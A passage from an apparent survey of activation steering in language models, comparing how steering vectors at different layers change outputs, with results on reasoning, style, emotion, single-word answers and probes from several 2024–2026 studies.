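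| What they trained | Qwen, sampled | Qwen, greedy | Llama, sampled | Llama, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.3 | 24.8 | 11.7 | 21.5 |
| Vector at the last layer | 29.4 | 38.7 | 14.7 | 21.6 |
| Vector at the second-to-last layer | 36.9 | 39.6 | 20.1 | 23.1 |
| Vector at the best single layer | 40.1 | 43.9 | 24.7 | 26.6 |
| The whole model | 43.8 | 46.0 | 26.4 | 28.4 |

With sampling, the last-layer vector closes about half of the gap between the original and fully trained models in Qwen, but only a fifth in Llama. A vector at the best single layer (16 in Qwen, 9 in Llama) closes almost 90% of the gap in both. A vector after the first layer closes more than 60%.

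### The last layer favours one word everywhere

The last-layer vector adds a nearly constant offset to the logits. Sinii and colleagues compared Qwen's next-token probabilities with and without the vector on 1,000 problems and found the largest increases for "To" as the first word of the answer. They then removed the vector and started each answer with "To". This raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the vector. Presumably an answer that opens with "To" tends to continue "To find the..." and work through the problem in steps.

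The vector also adds the same offset at every later token. This usually changes little, since a moderate boost leaves a very unlikely token unlikely, but it does some harm. In Llama, the last-layer vector mainly promotes "Step" at the start of the answer. With greedy decoding, it raised accuracy by 4.6 points on one benchmark and lowered it by 2.0 and 2.8 points on two others, and average accuracy barely changed. Starting the unsteered model's answer with "Step" worked better. Sinii and colleagues think this is probably because the vector acts the same way at every position, so it also disturbs later steps of the solution.

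If a late vector is weak because it is constant, then letting its strength vary should help. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, tested this by training vectors to make a model imitate a version of itself that had gone through reinforcement learning. Fixed vectors worked well at low and middle layers and poorly near the output. Retraining all the weights of a single layer worked at every depth they tried, so useful changes near the output do exist, but a fixed vector can't express them. Cai and colleagues then kept one direction $b$ per layer and multiplied it by a number between 0 and 1, computed from the current token's state:

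$$h' = h + \sigma(a \cdot h)\, b$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are trained vectors and $\sigma$ is the function that produces the multiplier. This gate improved results at all four late layers tested, while a control with the same number of parameters but a constant multiplier did not improve them. Near the output, most multipliers were close to 0 or 1, so the edit was switched on for some tokens and off for others. At lower layers, the multipliers spread over the whole range. The experiment is good evidence for the constant-offset argument because it changes only whether the edit can depend on the context, not its depth.

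Cai and colleagues also applied the unembedding directly to their vectors. From about layer 26 on, the vectors point towards words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively". Vectors from earlier layers steer better, but they give a mixture of word fragments and symbols hardly more concentrated than a random direction would. Billa found the opposite, that steering worked best where a concept was readable, but his concepts mostly corresponded to particular words. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) read themes off vectors at several depths of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, from programming terms at layer 2 to "because" and "therefore" at layer 30. They warn that such readings ignore what later layers do to the vector. Given Cai and colleagues' entropy measurements, the early readings deserve little weight.

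### What one remaining layer adds

The second-to-last layer is the simplest place to study how a network processes a steering vector, because only one attention step and one MLP follow. Sinii and colleagues took the vector they had trained there and inserted it at three points in the final layer. Inserted after the MLP, it worked about as well as the last-layer vector. Inserted between attention and the MLP, it kept over half of its gain in Qwen and about 70% in Llama. It had its full effect only when inserted before attention. Most of the useful processing therefore happens in the MLP.

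Attention contributes so little for a simple reason. For each position $i$, an attention head takes a weighted average of values from position $i$ and earlier positions $j$, with weights $a_{ij}$ that add up to 1. If the same vector $v$ goes in at every position, then (leaving normalisation aside)

$$\sum_j a_{ij}\,(h_j + v)\,W_V = \sum_j a_{ij}\, h_j W_V + v W_V$$

where $W_V$ is the matrix that computes the values. The extra term is the same whatever the weights are. In Qwen, adding the vector only to the values of one head brought back the missing part of the gain, while adding it to the inputs that determine any one head's weights did little. That head just supplies another fixed vector to the MLP. In Llama no single head explained the remainder. But in both models, a new vector trained directly in front of the MLP did about as well as the original.

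The second-to-last vector in Qwen promotes "To" at the start. It also promotes "calculations" where the model would have written "solution", which may keep the answer from ending too early, as well as newlines and comment markers that lead into worked code.

With sampling, this one layer of processing adds 7.5 points in Qwen, or 70% of the gap between the last-layer vector and the best one, and 5.4 points in Llama, just over half the gap. With greedy decoding it adds only 0.9 and 1.5 points, and most of the improvement comes from steering still earlier layers. The final MLP may help mainly by concentrating probability on good tokens, which matters much more when the model samples than when it always takes the top token.

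### How an early shift changes on the way

For the earlier layers, Sinii and colleagues recorded the shift (the steered state minus the unsteered one) at every later layer. They computed the cosine similarity between each token's shift and the average shift, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For a vector added after the first layer of Qwen, the average cosine was 0.96 one layer later, 0.52 after ten layers and 0.31 two layers before the last. It rose to 0.57 at the last layer.

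Squaring the cosine gives a rough estimate of how much of the shift is common to all tokens. This share starts above nine-tenths, falls to about a tenth, and ends at about a third. The rest of the shift depends on the context. In Llama the low point comes earlier, around layer 11, but the pattern is otherwise similar. So the later layers turn a constant shift into one that varies, as selectivity requires. The variation could be mostly noise, and the cosines can't be used to rule this out, but the gains in accuracy suggest that at least some of it is useful.

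The shift caused by an early steering vector differs from the vectors that training finds at later layers. In Qwen, the shift from layer 10 had a cosine of 0.51 with the vector trained at the next layer, 0.24 with the one four layers on, and less than 0.1 with the one at layer 19. Sinii and colleagues conclude that steering at different layers relies on different mechanisms. As support, they report that extra vectors trained at layers 14 and 15, at right angles to the originals, did worse.

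That inference is less secure than it looks, because two vectors can point in unrelated directions and have nearly the same effect on behaviour. Cai and colleagues trained eight sets of vectors in succession, each acting on a block of layers and each at right angles to all the earlier sets. On a science benchmark, the first set reached 67.5% and the eighth reached 62.0%.

For each steered layer in Qwen, Sinii and colleagues averaged the shift that steering caused at the final layer. The average shifts from any two layers before the last had a cosine similarity of at least 0.75, but their similarity to the last-layer vector was only about 0.21. Steering at almost any layer before the last thus produces a similar average change in the logits, along with changes that depend on the context. In this model, the last layer differs more from all the others than the early half differs from the late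 half.

### Bottlenecks at particular points

Steering can work differently at neighbouring layers for reasons other than depth. In Qwen, vectors at layers 23 and 24 reached only about 21% with sampling, while those at layers 22 and 25 reached 35.5% and 38.2%. Sinii and colleagues traced the loss to the normalisation step at the start of layer 25, and a vector trained just after that step recovered most of it. Anyone who tested only layer 24 as the "late" layer would have concluded that late steering fails in this model, although it works at layer 25.

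Where a vector is added within a layer can matter as much as which layer is steered. In follow-up experiments to *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, researchers steered a Llama and a Gemma model either between attention and the MLP or after the MLP. They used an idealised vector, the difference between a fine-tuned model's state and the original model's state on the same input, and measured whether the output moved closer to the fine-tuned model's on two-choice questions. In Llama, steering before the MLP worked at many layers and best in the middle. In Gemma, steering before the MLP did almost nothing beyond the first layer, but steering after the MLP worked, particularly in the middle layers.

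Something inside Gemma's MLPs therefore blocks the edit, but the cause is still unknown. The researchers first suspected that Gemma's activation function, which differs from the other model's, was suppressing the signal, but the terms that should have shown this were of similar size in both models. They tested only one model from each family, so the difference may not hold for the families in general. Still, two studies that both steer "layer 15" may be making edits with quite different effects.

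### Later layers that compensate

When researchers disable part of a network, later parts sometimes compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports this for whole attention layers in a test of factual recall. Late MLPs also tended to lower the score of whichever token ranked highest.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how much the rest of a network compensates when a single attention head's output on ordinary text is replaced with its output on an unrelated text. For example, if a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token, but replacing its output lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has repaired 0.3. They found such self-repair for many heads in the later layers, in models of several sizes and families. The repair was usually incomplete and varied widely between tokens, from none at all to more than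 the full loss.

Perhaps 30% of the repair comes from the final normalisation and needs no active response from later layers. Removing a head's output tends to reduce the norm of the residual stream, so the normalisation divides by a smaller number and scales up everything that is left. Another part comes from a small set of MLP neurons that normally cancel some of what earlier layers have written, and that cancel less once the head's output is gone.

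Both mechanisms could also weaken an added steering vector. A vector that increases the residual stream's norm makes the normalisation scale everything down, and it may give the cancelling neurons more to cancel. This is an inference, because Rushing and Nanda replaced the outputs of heads rather than adding steering vectors. Their results bear more directly on directional ablation. If someone deletes a direction at a single layer, later layers can write it back, and deleting it early leaves more layers that can do so.

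### Recovery in the middle of an answer

Models sometimes correct themselves in the text while the steering is still on. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models 38 "explain how" questions while steering every generated token towards an unrelated topic. They tuned the steering strength so that a judge model would give a first attempt about 30 out of 100. In one case, they asked Llama 3.3 70B to explain probability and steered it towards body positions. It wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, broke off with "Wait, I made a mistake!", and gave a second explanation that scored 75.

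This is rare. Llama 3.3 70B restarted and improved in 3.8% of 4,877 answers. Llama 3.1 8B and three Gemma 2 models did so in less than 1%. The count includes only explicit restarts, so it misses any answer that returns to the topic without comment. Without steering, the models never restarted in 7,892 answers. Telling the models to stop and get back on track if they noticed themselves going off topic raised the 70B model's rate of successful restarts to 14.8%.

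Reading its own off-topic text is enough to make the model restart, even if it doesn't detect the edit itself, but steering makes restarts rarer and less likely to help. McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered copy of the 70B model the off-topic openings of its steered answers. The unsteered copy restarted in 7 to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2 to 3% in matched steered runs. About 95% of its restarts improved the answer, compared with about half in the steered runs.

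It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic after correcting itself. Steered text scored 8.7 with no on-topic lead-in, 30.4 when it continued from clean, on-topic text, and 54.5 when it followed the model's own corrections. Relevant context therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The wording of the correction, or some internal process that accompanies it, must account for the rest.

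The evidence for the link to depth is much weaker. McKenzie and colleagues took their directions from layer 50 of the 80-layer 70B model but steered at layer 33, because that gave better results and clearer recoveries. They hypothesise that an earlier edit leaves the model more computation in which to process and correct it. They acknowledge that they chose the layer after seeing results, which could bias the findings. In Gemma 2 27B, they tried layers 22 and 34 of 46 and kept layer 22 because recoveries were more common there. That fits the hypothesis, but the recovery rate was below 1% even at layer 22.

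Comparing the five models doesn't help much either. McKenzie and colleagues steered the largest model, the 70B, at the smallest fractional depth, 0.41, compared with 0.48 to 0.62 for the others. Its higher recovery rate could come from its size, its training or the depth of the steering. A proper test would steer one model at many depths, with strengths set so that the first attempts are equally bad at each depth.

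### Detecting an injected concept

Some models can also report an added steering vector when asked. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tests this mainly in Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. The experimenters added a vector for one of 500 concepts, such as "bread", told the model that they may have injected a thought, and asked whether it detected one. When they added the vector at layer 37, the model reported an injected thought in about 39% of cases, and it never did so without an injection.

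The model detected the vector most often when it was added in the middle layers. When the experimenters started the model's reply with a claim of detection, it got better at naming the concept as the injection moved towards the late layers. Naming a concept injected late is easy because the vector already points towards the word. Detection takes further processing, in which many MLP features in the layers just after the injection each respond weakly to the vector. Together they suppress features at layer 45 and beyond that otherwise make the model answer "No". Replacing the output of the layer-45 MLP with its unsteered average cut detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. A vector added after these layers bypasses most of this circuit.

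The ability to detect an injected vector comes from post-training. Before post-training, the same model reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. Detecting an edit also doesn't mean resisting it, and the prompt had mentioned that an edit might come. Still, a middle-layer edit seems more likely than a late one to change what a model reports about its own state. Benchmarks would not measure that side effect, and it could spoil a test that depends on the model behaving as if it had not been edited.

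### Positions that later layers no longer read

An edit can also come too late because the information has already moved to other tokens. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) studied LLaVA-Next, a 7-billion-parameter model that converts an image into tokens and processes them together with the text. They built CAA vectors for 50 random pairs of image categories and added them only at the image tokens. A judge model rated how far the answers moved towards the new category and how coherent they were. Steering worked best in the early layers and weakened with depth.

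To find out why, they set the residual stream at all image tokens to zero, one layer at a time. This wrecked the answers in the early layers but made almost no difference to their coherence after layer 12 of 32. By that point, the model seems to have copied the relevant image information to the text positions, so changing the image tokens no longer affects the answer.

This evidence has two weaknesses. A fluent description of the wrong object would still count as coherent, so the test doesn't prove that the model had stopped using the image tokens. The comparison between layers also used vectors of the same magnitude, so if the stream grows with depth, the later edits were smaller relative to it. But the two experiments gave consistent results, and the explanation is plausible.

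CAA on text mostly avoids this limit because it steers each new token as the model generates it. An edit to only the prompt, or to one word in it, has to be made at a layer before later positions have finished attending to the edited tokens.

In the same experiments, later layers reshaped an edit. When Rajaram and colleagues steered a picture of hay bales on a farm towards "pizza", the model described a picnic, combining the new concept with the outdoor scene it retained from the original image. A constant offset favouring the word "pizza" would be unlikely to produce that description.

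### What to expect from comparisons between layers

If these mechanisms are general, a fixed vector should be less effective near the output, and the drop should be larger for behaviours that depend on context, such as reasoning, than for behaviours determined by a few words. The effect of a late edit should be easy to predict from its logit offset. Its side effects should be repetitive, with the same favoured words appearing where they don't belong.

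The effects of early edits should be harder to predict, because later layers may amplify the same vector on one prompt, reshape it on another and compensate for it on a third. An average over a few prompts will therefore be unreliable. A sharp dip in the effect at one or two layers probably comes from a local bottleneck. Multiple-choice tests will overstate control over long answers because they end before the model can restart its answer. If McKenzie and colleagues are right about depth, these tests will overstate control more for early edits.

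The results with gates also suggest a way to test why late edits cause side effects. If the main reason is that they act on every token in the same way, a gate that switches them off where they aren't needed should remove much of the damage, even if the edits stay in a late layer.

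## Layer-by-layer tests of how strongly steering works

Applying a fixed edit at a late layer mostly makes certain words more likely. Late layers should therefore do badly in tests of behaviour that runs through a whole answer, such as tone or style, and better when the target is a particular word. Researchers can check this with a layer sweep, which repeats the same intervention at each layer. The sweeps published in 2026 mostly fit the prediction, but most of them measure only how strongly steering works, not its side effects. The layers where steering is strongest are not always the ones where it does the least damage.

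### Making a model write like a user

Developers often test chatbots on simulated users, which are language models playing the part of a person. These simulated users tend to write long, polite, complete messages, as an assistant would. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this by steering. They had Qwen 3.5 9B reflect on 720 real conversations, both as the user and as the assistant. Their steering vector is the average difference between the residual streams at the first token of the two reflections.

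They then added the vector at one layer at a time, from layer 1 to 31, while the model wrote requests for 100 tasks, such as assembling flat-pack furniture. At each layer, they set the vector's length to 10%, 20% or 30% of the stream's, so that steering wouldn't seem weaker at late layers just because the stream was longer there.

A judge model scored each message from 1 to 5 for how much it resembled a real user's, considering its brevity, its informality and how little information it gave at once. Without steering, the average was 1.51. Steering at layers 11 to 13, a little over a third of the way through the network, raised the average by about 2 points and worked better than asking the model to write like a user. At these layers, increasing the dose from 20% to 30% added about half a point. From layer 16 on, a 30% dose often worked no better than 10%, and from layer 19 on it was sometimes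 worse. Thirty people who rated a sample of the layer-11 messages largely agreed with the judge.

In Qwen, the late layers level off near the bottom of their S-curves, so raising the strength isn't enough to make steering work well there. Bhalla and colleagues (2024) had earlier found that in GPT-2 small, which has only 12 layers, most of the differences between depths disappeared once they raised the strength. Both findings can be right if every layer in GPT-2 small can reach the top of its S-curve, since enough strength would then make the layers look alike.

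In a finer test of layers 10 to 14 in Qwen, Jeong and colleagues also measured how much of each message repeated the wording of the task description, on a scale from 0 to 1. At layer 11, a dose of 30% gave a user-likeness score of 3.39 and an overlap of 0.63. At layer 14, the same dose gave a score of only 2.70, but a dose of 40% gave 3.42 with an overlap of 0.47. Layer 14 therefore needed a larger dose to reach about the same score, but its messages copied less of the task description. This test covers only one side effect in a few layers, but it shows how comparing layers at the same dose can lead to choosing the wrong one.

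The best layers also differed between models. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering worked best in layers 1 to 10 and faded after layer 12, so "middle" describes the effective range only loosely. In IBM's Granite 3.3 8B, it worked best near layer 12 and at layers 19 to 23. Jeong and colleagues treat these two sweeps as qualitative evidence because both models sometimes produced repeated words and meaningless tokens at a dose of 30%.

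### Four behaviours in three models

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, compared layers for four behaviours: positive sentiment, disagreeing with a user's misconceptions (the opposite of sycophancy), replying respectfully to provocation (the opposite of toxicity) and refusing harmful requests. They argue that a CAA vector pushes some inputs the wrong way because the model is far more sensitive to some directions than to others. A small change to the vector along a "sharp" direction has large effects that vary erratically from prompt to prompt, while one along a "flat" direction has small, consistent effects. They find these directions from the second derivatives of a loss, the negative log-probability of a token that signals the wanted behaviour, such as "Great" for positive sentiment.

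The comparison across layers used only the part of the CAA vector that lies along the flattest directions, rescaled to the vector's original length. The goal was to find the layer with the lowest anti-steer rate, averaged over ten steering strengths. The anti-steer rate is the share of inputs on which the steered model gives the unwanted token a higher probability than the wanted one at the first generated token. The formula doesn't subtract the unsteered model's preference, so a high rate may partly reflect a preference the model had before steering.

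The table gives the best layer for each behaviour, with the three layers they tested in brackets.

| Behaviour | Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers) | Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | Mistral-7B (32 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | 21 (7, 14, 21) | 16 (8, 16, 24) | 15 (8, 15, 21) |
| Less sycophancy | 14 (10, 14, 16) | 14 (10, 14, 16) | 19 (19, 20, 21) |
| Less toxicity | 10 (10, 16, 22) | 20 (10, 12, 20) | 21 (8, 15, 21) |
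| More refusal | 20 (10, 16, 20) | 10 (10, 16, 20) | 8 (8, 10, 12) |

The best layers for sentiment and sycophancy lie at fractional depths between 0.44 and 0.75. For toxicity and refusal, they range from 0.25 to 0.71, with no pattern across models. However, three layers per case are too few to locate a peak. In eight of the twelve cases, the best layer was the earliest or latest one tested, so a layer outside the tested range may work better. For example, the refusal result for Mistral shows only that layer 8 worked better than layers 10 and 12.

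The anti-steer rates that Azizi and colleagues print beside these layers don't show how close the contests were, because in ten of the twelve entries the percentage equals the layer's fractional depth. Layer 8 of 32, for example, is listed at "25%", and layer 20 of 28 at "71%". They probably entered depths by mistake. Elsewhere they confirm the rate for sentiment at layer 21 in Qwen, where the flat vector never pushed the wrong way in 1,000 evaluations.

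Other results from the same paper suggest that a poor score in a layer sweep may reflect a poor vector rather than an unsuitable layer. At layer 19 in Mistral, the plain CAA vector against sycophancy left the wanted token slightly less likely than the unwanted one, by 0.028, while the flat vector put the wanted token ahead by 0.317. A sweep with plain CAA would therefore have rejected a layer that works. The same problem appeared in longer text at layer 13, where removing the sharp component from the sentiment vector raised the sentiment score from 0.67 to 0.97 out of 1, even though that component made up at most a few percent of the vector's squared length.

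### An author's style

In *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer*, Popp, Liu and colleagues (2026) steered the 36-layer model Qwen3-4B to write scientific abstracts in a particular author's style. To keep the topic constant, they took three abstracts by that author and had the model write its own abstract of each paper. The steering vector was the average difference between the residual streams on the two versions. A classifier then attributed the steered text to one of 203 authors.

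The classifier identified the right author 36.0% of the time when the vectors were added at layers 18 to 20, 35.0% at layers 20 to 22, and only 2.5% at all 36 layers. Because the classifier also uses the topic, the meaningful range of scores is narrower than 0 to 100%. On a separate test set, it attributed 31.0% of unsteered abstracts and only 53.2% of real ones to the right author.

Popp and colleagues conclude that this kind of steering needs a narrow band of middle layers. Their data support the claim that the band should be narrow better than the claim that it should be in the middle. They report no results for an early or late band on its own, and the two bands they compare overlap, with results that differ by about two abstracts. They note that an earlier study of style vectors, by other researchers, chose the same band in a 32-layer model.

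### Single-word answers favour late layers

The clearest evidence for late layers comes from Billa, who used prompts with one-token answers. The prompts cover arithmetic ("2 + 5 ="), geography ("Paris is the capital of"), sequences ("Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,"), word changes ("The opposite of hot is") and analogies. For each task, Billa chose one answer, such as "November" for sequences. The steering vector is the average stream on prompts with that answer minus the average on the others. For sequences, adding this vector to the stream on the other prompts should make the model answer "November" more often.

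Billa numbers the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B from 0 to 25. The best layer for steering was between 22 and 24 in all five tasks. At layer 13, the middle of the network, the vector raised the target's probability by 0.006 in arithmetic and had no measurable effect in the other four tasks.

Billa's test for where steering will work uses the logit lens, which applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix $W$ to the stream at layer $\ell$. The score is the share of the $N$ prompts on which the top token is the correct answer $t_i$:

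$$A_{\text{lin}}(\ell) = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\Big\{\, i \;:\; \arg\max_v \big(W\,\text{Norm}(h_\ell^{(i)})\big)_v = t_i \Big\}$$

For all five tasks, the score was zero up to layer 15 and rose steeply between layers 18 and 24. Billa found the same late rise in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, where the score stayed at zero for the first 70 to 80% of the layers.

A low score could mean either that the model hasn't worked out the answer yet or that it stores the answer in a form the unembedding can't read. To tell these apart, Billa trained a small network to correct each state before the unembedding reads it. This leads to three regimes:

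- If the trained network fails too, the answer isn't there yet, and Billa expects no steering method to work.
- If the trained network succeeds and the logit lens fails, the answer is present but a vector made from averages won't work. A nonlinear method might.
- If the logit lens succeeds, a vector made from averages should work.

At layer 13, the trained network could already decode most answers for sequences, geography and arithmetic. For sequences, it reached 91% accuracy as early as layer 5. For word changes and analogies, it failed on most prompts until layer 19 or 20. The middle layer therefore seems to fail for different reasons in different tasks. Billa steered only with averages, so the predictions about other methods remain untested.

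Across the layers of Gemma-2-2B, the logit-lens score and the gain from steering had a rank correlation of 0.72 to 0.87, depending on the task. Both rise with depth, which would produce a correlation even if they were otherwise unrelated. After controlling for layer number, Billa still found a correlation of 0.51 over all five tasks, although the remaining correlation for geography alone was not statistically significant.

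The correlations between concepts, 0.86 to 0.91, should also be discounted somewhat. They come from pairs such as Europe and Asia or hot and cold, many of which have a score near zero and don't respond to steering at any layer. Among pairs with a score above 0.1, the correlation falls to about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B, but stays between 0.84 and 0.93 in two Qwen models and Llama-3.1-8B. Steering can also fail when a concept is readable. For example, Gemma's score for even against odd numbers is 0.27, but steering moved the answer by less than one percentage point because the vector doesn't point towards the word "odd".

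### Probability gained per unit of disturbance

Billa also measured a side effect that most sweeps leave out, the KL divergence that the steering edit causes on 50 unrelated prompts. Steering efficiency is the gain in the target's probability divided by this divergence. The table compares Gemma-2-2B's middle layer with its layer that has the highest logit-lens score.

| Task | Late layer | Gain, late layer | Efficiency, late layer | Gain, layer 13 | Efficiency, layer 13 |
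|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 24 | 0.157 | 1.310 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Word changes | 24 | 0.386 | 0.831 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Analogies | 24 | 0.191 | 0.415 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Arithmetic | 23 | 0.239 | 0.837 | 0.006 | 0.094 |
| Geography | 25 | 0.003 | 0.279 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The late layers are more efficient in every row because their gains are larger, not because they disturb unrelated prompts less. In arithmetic, dividing the gain by the efficiency gives a KL divergence of about 0.29 at layer 23 and 0.06 at layer 13, so the late edit disturbs unrelated prompts more, but its gain is larger by an even greater factor.

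Comparing efficiency at a single strength can mislead, because halving a small strength doubles the efficiency. Dividing the squared gain by the KL divergence avoids this. For arithmetic, the result is about 0.2 at layer 23 and 0.0006 at layer 13, so a difference in strength could hardly explain the late layer's advantage. But this calculation assumes small edits. Billa added each layer's vector at its natural length without equalising relative strength across layers, so much stronger steering at layer 13 might still have an effect.

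The exact efficiencies are less certain than the contrast with zero, because Billa reports a gain of 0.157 for sequences at layer 24 in this comparison and 0.350 in another. Steering at a later layer also isn't always better. In the geography row, steering works best at layer 22 and has almost no effect at the last layer, even though the logit-lens score peaks there.

Billa also measured how strongly the rest of the network amplifies a small random push. Steering worked best where this amplification was weakest, with rank correlations between −0.73 and −0.99 across layers. At least part of this pattern arises because Billa measured amplification per unit of vector length, and the residual stream in Gemma models grows with depth. A push of the same length is therefore larger relative to the stream at an earlier layer, so the correlations alone don't show that earlier edits are inherently more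 chaotic.

Late layers probably have the advantage because the model assembles a one-word answer late. For the prompt "Big Ben is located in", the residual stream at the last word may not contain "London" until attention and the MLPs have retrieved it. A push towards "Paris" at layer 13 comes before this retrieval, so the later layers still add "London". A disposition such as informality is different because no single stored answer overwrites it, and later layers can use the pushed state in choosing every word. Billa's experiments don't test this explanation.

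They also don't show that late layers are best for steering in general. All the sweeps score single tokens, the largest model has 8 billion parameters, and the comparison of efficiency between layers covers only the five tasks in Gemma-2-2B.

The same split can appear within a single kind of task. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) steer models to follow instructions and to take on character traits. They use middle layers for character traits and most instructions, but in some models they use late layers for writing in capital letters. This makes sense because writing in capitals mostly means choosing the upper-case version of a token whose meaning the model has already determined. But a list of chosen layers is weaker evidence than a full sweep, since it doesn't show how much worse steering would have worked at the other layers.

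### Why the most readable layer may be the wrong one to steer

Researchers often choose a layer with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from the internal state, assuming that the property is easiest to change where it is easiest to read. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, using emotions in three models that accept text, audio and images. They trained probes to recognise five emotions and used vectors for joy, anger and sadness to steer the models' written output. The added vector's length was the same fraction of the stream's length at every layer, 12% in the main runs. A separate classifier measured the emotion in the output.

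| Model | Layers | Depth where probes read best | Depth where steering works best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 0.29 | 0.54 |

In every model Wang and colleagues tested, the layer where probes were most accurate was 7 to 10 layers away from the layer where steering worked best. They recommend steering at fractional depths of about 0.5 to 0.75, regardless of the probe results. Probe accuracy is still somewhat useful as a guide, since its correlation with steering effect across layers was 0.36 to 0.55. Before running the study, they decided to conclude that probe accuracy and steering effect diverge if the correlation was below 0.30 or the peaks were at least five layers apart. The results met only the second criterion.

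A probe can be accurate at a layer where steering has little effect. It may detect a difference that later layers don't use, or it may have so many inputs that it can nearly always find some way to separate two groups. Billa trained an ordinary linear probe on the 2,304 numbers in Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, and it was more than 93% accurate at every layer, including the first, where steering did nothing. For sequences, steering at the layer where the probe was most accurate raised the target's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering.

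A probe may also detect a property best in layers after the model has finished using it. Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens to Qwen2.5-Omni and found that the word for the target emotion typically entered the top 50 candidates at layer 23. Steering had its strongest effect at about layer 19 or 20 and almost none from layer 25 on. They suggest that by then the next word is already determined, so steering can no longer change it.

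This is nearly the reverse of Billa's result, in which steering began to work only once the unembedding could decode the answer. Most of the difference is probably due to what was measured: Billa scored the next token, while Wang and colleagues scored passages of up to 80 tokens, which can express joy in almost any words. Both groups advise against trusting a trained probe, but they recommend different replacements, each suited to the outcome its study measured.

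Wang and colleagues also propose a formula for the effect of steering at layer $\ell$ in a network whose last layer is $L$:

$$\text{effect}(\ell) \propto \max\big(0,\ \text{probe}(\ell)-\theta\big)\times\max\big(0,\ L-\ell-\tau\big)$$

The first factor requires that the probe can read the property well enough, and the second that enough layers remain to act on it. The thresholds $\theta$ and $\tau$ were fitted separately for each model. The formula gave the right peak in Qwen but missed by one layer in Phi-4 and by nine in MiniCPM. With two adjustable thresholds for each peak, the close matches in Qwen and Phi-4 are only weak evidence for the formula, so the large miss in MiniCPM is more informative. It is still reasonable to think that steering needs both a formed concept and some remaining computation, but the formula can't yet replace testing each layer.

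### One layer or several

In Wang and colleagues' study of Qwen2.5-Omni, adding a joy vector at layer 18 raised the classifier's probability of joy by 0.15. This was about seven times the gain of 0.02 at layer 27, where the probes performed best. The ratio is imprecise because the gain at layer 27 was the same as with a random vector and could be zero, and the confidence interval at layer 18 just includes zero. A separate sweep with more generated answers found a similar gain of 0.19 at layer 18. Adding the vectors at layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 together raised the probability by 0.55, 26 times the gain at layer 27, but this compares four layers with one.

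The comparison also doesn't show that four layers are better than one. Each injection was 12% as long as the stream, so the four-layer edit delivered about four times the dose. Wang and colleagues don't report a single-layer injection at 48%. They tested pairs of layers. For joy, 8 of 12 pairs had a larger effect than the sum of the two layers' separate effects, but a higher dose alone might also produce this if the single injections sat on the flat lower part of the S-curve. For sadness, half the pairs did worse than the best single layer.

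The four-layer recipe also didn't work in every model. It raised joy by 0.42 in Phi-4 but by only 0.02 in MiniCPM, no more than chance. This also weakens the evidence for a shared steering zone, because MiniCPM's zone is inferred only from the peak of a single-layer curve, and the model barely responds even to the stronger four-layer edit. The size of the effect in Qwen also depends on the judge. The gain in joy was 0.25 when GPT-5.5 graded a larger sample. The four-layer edit raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.62 to 8.39, but there is no single-layer figure for comparison.

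Heyman and Vandeputte argue that editing several layers might achieve something that one edit can't, because an instruction in the prompt influences the model through attention at every layer. An edit at one layer can fully imitate the instruction only if the instruction has no influence in later layers. They therefore trained two kinds of edit to imitate prompts, one at a single layer and the other at all layers. In both, the strength varies from token to token, because they found that a prompt changes the stream strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. They trained the all-layer edits jointly, so that each layer's edit accounts for its effect on later layers.

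Without such coordination, editing every layer can ruin the output, as it did for Popp and colleagues. Each of their style vectors at layers 18 to 20 was about 30% as long as the stream. If the vectors at the other layers were of similar relative size, 36 of them together would outweigh the original content. Even if they were all at right angles to one another, their sum would be about 1.8 times as long as the stream, ignoring any growth of the stream with depth.

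Popp and colleagues also trained a network to predict the vectors from an author's abstracts, setting their direction and length at each layer. These vectors worked when applied at all 36 layers, reaching a style accuracy of 35.0%, so the collapse came from the particular vectors and not simply from the number of layers. Applied only at layers 18 to 20, the predicted vectors reached 34.0%, a difference of about two abstracts. A judge model preferred the steered abstract to the author's own 97.5% of the time with the three layers and 89.6% of the time with all 36. The judge tends to favour machine-written text, so only the difference between these figures is meaningful. The three-layer edit did less damage to the quality of the writing while giving nearly the same control over style.

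## Edits to the output logits

Because a logit edit changes only the scores of the candidate tokens, it requires no choice of layer, and it works even for users who can see a model's token probabilities but not its internal states. In its simplest form, the edit adds a fixed number $b_k$ to the logit of each chosen token $k$:

$$z'_k = z_k + b_k$$

Adding a fixed list of values to the logits has the same limits as adding a vector after the last layer, so the best-known early methods recalculated the values at every token, using other models given the same text.

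### Steering with a second model

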